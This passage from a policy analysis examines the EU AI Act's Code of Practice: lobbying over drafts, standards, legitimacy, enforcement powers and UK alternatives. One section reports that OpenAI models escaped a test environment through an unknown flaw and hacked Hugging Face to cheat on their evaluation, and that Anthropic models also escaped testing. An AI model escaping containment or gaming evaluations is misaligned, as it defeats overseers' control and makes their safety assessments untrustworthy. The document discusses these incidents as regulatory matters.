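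Copyright drew the heaviest lobbying. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to risk measures was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. The second draft would have required companies to check third-party datasets for copyright problems and ban infringing uses of their models. Google and Microsoft objected that the measures would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft replaced the check with reasonable efforts to obtain information, and the ban with reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

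The final Code has five copyright measures, according to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service. The third draft had a sixth, on third-party datasets. Torchio and Goodgeri complained that the Code's core copyright rules now cover only data that companies collect by crawling the web, although developers also get data in other ways. The European Writers' Council argued that authors cannot file complaints or check whether companies respect their opt-outs unless they know which works the companies used.

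However, Martin Ebers, a legal scholar with no stake in AI sales, also opposed this measure. In April 2025 he argued in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025) that the third draft's measure on third-party datasets imposed an obligation found nowhere in the Act. If he was right, deleting it was a legal correction that the drafters should have made even if no company had asked. Either industry pressure or the legal argument could explain the deletion, and the drafts don't show which persuaded the chairs.

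Ebers made the same objection to risk assessment by outsiders, which the Act doesn't expressly require and the industry also opposed, but here the chairs kept it. This is better evidence against full capture than industry's attacks on the Code, because companies in a negotiation have a reason to complain about every draft, however mild. Twelve European digital associations called the third draft insufficient and too heavy on reporting, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. A lobby paper in the German parliament's register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, called the rules "overly prescriptive" and said members of civil society led the working groups.

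The companies' best bargaining tool was their signature. Meta and Google had both cast doubt on whether they would sign early in 2025, and a code without signatories would have embarrassed the Commission. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign". Peukert similarly thought that the text published on 10 July must already have respected the limits set by all the key actors, because otherwise the signatures and the official assessments could not have followed within three weeks. Equal access to workshops would not have removed this leverage, since it comes with any voluntary code. The Commission also had leverage, because it could threaten to impose common rules.

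Torchio and Goodgeri concluded that the drafters made significant concessions, especially in the last few months, but called the result an "acceptable compromise". That seems right. Large companies weakened several provisions and were probably the main cause of the change on discrimination, but they did not control the text, and Meta disliked it enough not to sign.

### Corporate influence on standards

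Companies can take a more direct part in writing Europe's AI standards than they did in writing the Code. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that the responsible committee, JTC 21, draws on more than 1,000 experts in five working groups, though that figure is not broken down by employer. Company experts who join can help write the drafts, whereas companies could only comment on the Code. The committee also seeks consensus, which gives a persistent objector more power than it would have against independent chairs.

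*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) repeats an older warning that standards may favour large companies over citizens and small firms. Small European groups could lose further influence when the work takes place at the international bodies ISO and IEC, because experts from all over the world take part there. Standards bodies also charge for copies of their documents. The EU's Court of Justice has found an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards, and ISO and IEC have gone to court over the consequences.

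None of this proves that companies have distorted a particular AI standard. But it is awkward for critics of the Code, because if a harmonised standard ever replaces the Code, the drafting will move from independent experts to a committee in which companies can help write the text. The Commission has not yet asked for a standard on general-purpose models.

### Who answers for the Code?

Even a code free of corporate influence might lack legitimacy. Ebers pointed out that an EU regulation governs how standards are made, while the Code's drafters had only a few vague sentences in Article 56 to guide them. No law specified how to choose the chairs, how long participants would have to comment, or how to settle disagreements. He objected that academics, many without legal training or experience with standards, were leading work that would shape how the Commission enforces a statute.

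Some of Ebers's criticism went too far. He wrote that the European Parliament had no input and member states no oversight, but the chairs met representatives of both during the drafting. Member states did have only a small role, mainly because the AI Board's group on general-purpose models began work after the drafting had started. Ebers also expected the Commission to adopt the Code through an implementing act, which cannot lawfully add to a statute. The Commission never adopted one, so that objection no longer applies. His complaint about procedure still stands, since the AI Omnibus changed how the Commission assesses a code but added no rules on how to write one.

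Peukert, who is far more sympathetic to the process, found a related weakness. The chairs wrote the text, the companies signed it, and the Commission and the Board assessed it. Nobody controlled all three steps or held a formal vote. He still thought the support of so many parties gave the Code fairly solid legitimacy. But if a measure turns out badly, the Commission can blame the independent experts, and the experts can say they had no power to give the Code legal effect.

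Each expert also signed a declaration that forbids disclosing details of the drafting until 10 July 2030 unless the AI Office gives written permission. Confidentiality may have helped people negotiate frankly, but without that permission it also prevents the best witnesses to any capture from discussing those details for five years. The Office has promised to review the Code at least twice in that period.

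### The code on AI-generated content

The AI Office used largely the same method for its second code, which covers the marking of AI-generated content. Under Article 50 of the Act, providers must add machine-readable marks to content their systems generate, and those who use AI to make deepfakes must label them. Independent experts again wrote successive drafts for an official assessment, and the Commission published the second draft on 5 March 2026. Torchio and Goodgeri had hoped the Commission would use this code to show an improved procedure, and had urged it to adopt official guidelines for drafting codes.

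The EU's transparency code for AI-generated content drew many more signatories than the 2025 Code, which had 21 full signatories. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that a first list of more than 180 signatories had been published by the time the duties on AI-generated content took effect on 2 August 2026. About half are small or recently founded organisations, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). The difference in numbers is weak evidence of which text is better, because these duties apply to far more organisations. The code has one section for providers and another for companies that use their systems, and the second attracted signatories such as Lufthansa and the jeweller Bulgari.

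The AI Office invited the signatories to join two new task forces from September 2026 to share experience and comment on how the code works in practice. Meta, which refused to sign any part of the 2025 Code, signed the providers' section of this code.

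## Can a voluntary code be enforced?

The Commission cannot fine a company for breaking the 2025 Code, only for breaking the AI Act. Under the current *Article 101* of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider that infringed the Act's rules, ignored or misled the Commission when it asked for information, failed to carry out a corrective measure, or refused access to a model that the Commission wanted to test. The provider must also have acted intentionally or negligently.

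A broken commitment can still serve as evidence that a company has breached the Act. Suppose a signatory releases a model without the outside risk assessment that the Code calls for. The Commission would have to show that, without it, the company had failed to assess its systemic risks as Article 55 requires. The company could answer that its own staff had assessed them well enough. Measures are therefore easier to enforce the closer they are to the wording of the Act, while compliance with those that go further depends mostly on goodwill.

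### From a question to a fine

The Commission can start with a request for information under Article 91. Companies have a legal duty to answer, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request and then fine it for not replying, even if its models are safe.

Article 92 allows the Commission to test the model itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the infrastructure that hosts it, including every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. Outside experts may run the tests, but the Commission must first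 consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can then ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments during this dialogue, the Commission can make them binding by decision. This is the closest the Act comes to making a voluntary promise enforceable, and it applies to one provider at a time.

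In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on a preliminary finding that the provider broke the Act. This power comes from the implementing regulation, but Articles 91 to 93 of the Act don't mention interim bans. A company that received one might therefore argue in court that the Commission had given itself a power lawmakers didn't grant.

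Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, 3 percent is €3 billion, or about 11 days of sales. For a start-up with a turnover of €20 million, 3 percent is €600,000, so the €15 million maximum applies, which is nine months of sales. The same is true of any provider with a turnover below €500 million, though €15 million is a smaller share of a larger turnover. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to fine a start-up nine months of sales, but the maximum is a far greater threat to small providers than to large ones. A large provider probably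 has more to fear from losing the European market than from a fine.

Article 111 of the Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to ensure that models on the market before 2 August 2025 comply. Developers replace their leading models so often that the extra time matters little for the newest ones, but it gives companies longer to bring older models they still offer into compliance.

### The first four months

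The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

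The hardest case so far concerns the summer's security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on their evaluation, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Anthropic's models had also escaped from testing, affecting three outside organisations.

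On 11 September, the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a possible recall over specific incidents. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. News of the requests broke on 9 October, in dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The same day, the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents.

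The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests and was still assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. By 6 December, the Commission had announced no model evaluation, corrective measure or fine.

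Any investigation will face a dispute over whether the Act covers the two incidents. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Legal experts told reporters in October that the incidents might therefore fall outside the Act. Bloomberg's sources, however, said they could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code's safety chapter, which asks companies to look for risks during development as well as after release. If the research exemption covers testing during development, signatories have no enforceable duty to keep that part of their promise, and the Code would amount to self-regulation for that part.

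It is too early to tell whether signing brings gentler treatment. Virkkunen said some providers received no safety questions in August because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. That fits the promise of a more cooperative approach to signatories, but she didn't name the providers. The two companies under the most public scrutiny have signed the whole Code, so signing does not prevent awkward questions. The copyright requests went to more than 30 companies, and the Commission's September list had only 21 full signatories, so some recipients must have been outside the Code. Meta, the best-known company that refused to sign, did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted it.

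### How serious are the weaknesses?

A vague commitment is hard to enforce because a company can claim to have met it in many ways. GovAI found this problem in the Code's treatment of biological risks, and the drafters had already dropped the performance indicators that might have helped. The AI Office could partly make up for this by insisting on good tests, but the usual public tests don't measure what it needs to know.

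*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's list of dangerous capabilities and tendencies with six public benchmarks, the standard question sets for evaluating models. Five of the six appeared in large developers' documentation. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and the researchers checked a language model's labels against theirs before using the model to classify all 194,955 questions. On average, 61.6 percent of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up, and 31.2 percent concerned unreliable performance. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

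The study did not measure any signatory's compliance or include developers' private tests. Exam-style questions are also unlikely to show whether an AI agent can escape from a test environment. The finding is still useful to the AI Office, because a company that offered only these benchmark scores as proof of safety would leave out loss of control, one of the four risks named in the Code.

There is little evidence on whether signatories keep their commitments. The European Commission states in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that most providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code and are implementing it, but a general assurance from the regulator doesn't establish how well they are implementing it.

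The evidence is better for the public summary of training content, which the Act itself requires. Euractiv reported in August 2026 that many developers had published only superficial information or none. Some of the gaps may be lawful, because older models have until 2027 to comply. But the duty had applied to new models for a year, and anyone can check whether a summary exists. If companies neglected a duty this easy to check while nobody could fine them, the AI Office has little reason to trust their promises about things that are harder to check.

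Critics also object that the AI Office relies too much on what companies declare about themselves. In November 2026, the think tanks The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter to EU leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also signed it. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories wanted the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, for example about computing power and test results, and to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

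The European Commission already has the legal means to do most of this. It can inspect a model's weights and fine a provider for a misleading answer to a formal request. In August it announced that it had opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on a provider's models. These channels could help with the problem Braithwaite described, that bad news stays inside the company. The objection describes the Commission's practice better than its powers, because all it is known to have done so far is ask companies questions.

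The Commission's ability to check more depends partly on its staff. Stan put the unit responsible for evaluations at 36 people in July 2026. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen, replying to a member of the European Parliament, gave a slightly higher figure of more than 40 people in the AI safety unit, out of more than 140 in the whole AI Office. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds.

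Forty people could plausibly read the safety plans of a few frontier developers, but they would struggle to evaluate several new models at once, especially if a company contested the results. The Commission can call on the Scientific Panel's 60 members and on outside evaluators, but many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. A strict reading of the independence rules would reduce the number of eligible experts.

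The critics' weakest point is that companies are free to withdraw. A company that leaves keeps its legal duties, as X did when it left the Disinformation Code. The only commitments it could drop without penalty are any that go beyond the Act. The threat to leave may therefore matter more than leaving, since it gives companies some influence over how strictly the AI Office interprets the Code.

The Commission has answered its critics by saying that cooperation comes first. According to EUbusiness, it promised to spend the first year helping providers comply, especially those that follow the Code. Cooperation is the base of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, and the Commission took a small step up when it moved from voluntary documents to formal requests. If the Commission finds that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the Act and does nothing more, other companies will have less reason to take the Code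 seriously.

### The United Kingdom's alternatives

The UK has tried several ways of governing AI with codes and pledges, with very different amounts of law behind them.

| | Who writes the detail? | What does following it give a company? | What can an authority do about a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code under Article 56 | Independent experts, after consulting companies and others | Evidence of compliance | Enforce the AI Act, with fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
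| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Each company, within a common outline | Nothing, in law | Nothing |
| AI Cyber Security Code | The government, after consultation | Nothing, in law | Nothing under the code itself |
| Data protection pledges | Each company, after pressure from the regulator | No legal protection | Enforce data protection law |
| Ofcom's online safety codes | The regulator, subject to Parliament | The law treats it as complying | Enforce the Online Safety Act, with fines of up to 10% of turnover or £18 million |

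The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies initially signed, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks, to define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model it could not keep below that point. Article 55 of the EU AI Act contains no such explicit requirement to stop. But under the Commitments each company sets its own limits, and no authority can penalise one that ignores them. This undemanding design attracted Meta, which later refused to sign the EU's 2025 Code.

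The AI Cyber Security Code, which the UK government published in January 2025, is voluntary but has had influence abroad. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. ETSI, a European standards body with British members, based a technical specification on the code within about three months, and later a full European standard, EN 304 223. Customers can write the standard into their contracts, so a supplier may have to follow it even if no regulator is involved. Following the standard does not give a company the presumption of conformity under the AI Act. This route reached other countries quickly compared with an Article 56 code, but no statute sets out what companies must achieve.

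The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, has bargained with companies directly. In October 2026 it announced that ten AI companies had made or promised changes to how they handle personal data (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). The ten were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. Some offered clearer information about how they use data, while others offered better ways for people to exercise their rights or tougher checks on safeguards.

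These pledges are backed by law. The ICO told developers that they must have a lawful basis for using personal data in training and must show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. It is monitoring their progress and has opened formal investigations into X and xAI over personal data and sexualised images made with the Grok system. The approach brought in Meta and DeepSeek, neither of which signed the 2025 Code. However, it covers only personal data, so it would not apply to a model that helped someone build a weapon. Separate pledges are also harder for outsiders to compare than commitments to a common text. The ICO is preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which could provide a common text.

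Ofcom, the communications regulator, has much stronger codes under the Online Safety Act 2023. It writes them itself after public consultation, and Parliament can reject them. An online platform that follows the measures in a code counts as complying with the duty they cover. It may choose other measures, but must then record them and show that they work. These codes are closer to hard law than to co-regulation, judged by who writes the detail.

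Ofcom's method gives platforms more certainty than the 2025 Code gives its signatories, and it gives the public a text that an accountable authority wrote. But if a platform follows a code that turns out to be too weak, Ofcom generally has to change the code before it can demand more, while the Commission can tell a signatory at any time that following the Code wasn't enough. Ofcom's method was also slower. Its first codes took effect in March 2025, about 17 months after the Online Safety Act became law, whereas the 2025 Code appeared 11 months after the AI Act entered into force.

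In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer requests for information. A lawyer for 4chan had already said that it would not pay. The Commission could impose a fine for the same failure under Article 101 of the AI Act, and large AI developers with offices and customers in Europe would find it harder to refuse.

The Online Safety Act covers services such as social media and search engines, and applies only partly to chatbots. It does not regulate the development of frontier models. The UK government promised in July 2024 to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but at the start of 2026 it had not introduced a bill. The government's AI Security Institute employs more than 100 technical staff, over twice as many people as the Commission has in its AI safety unit, but it tests unreleased models only with the companies' agreement.
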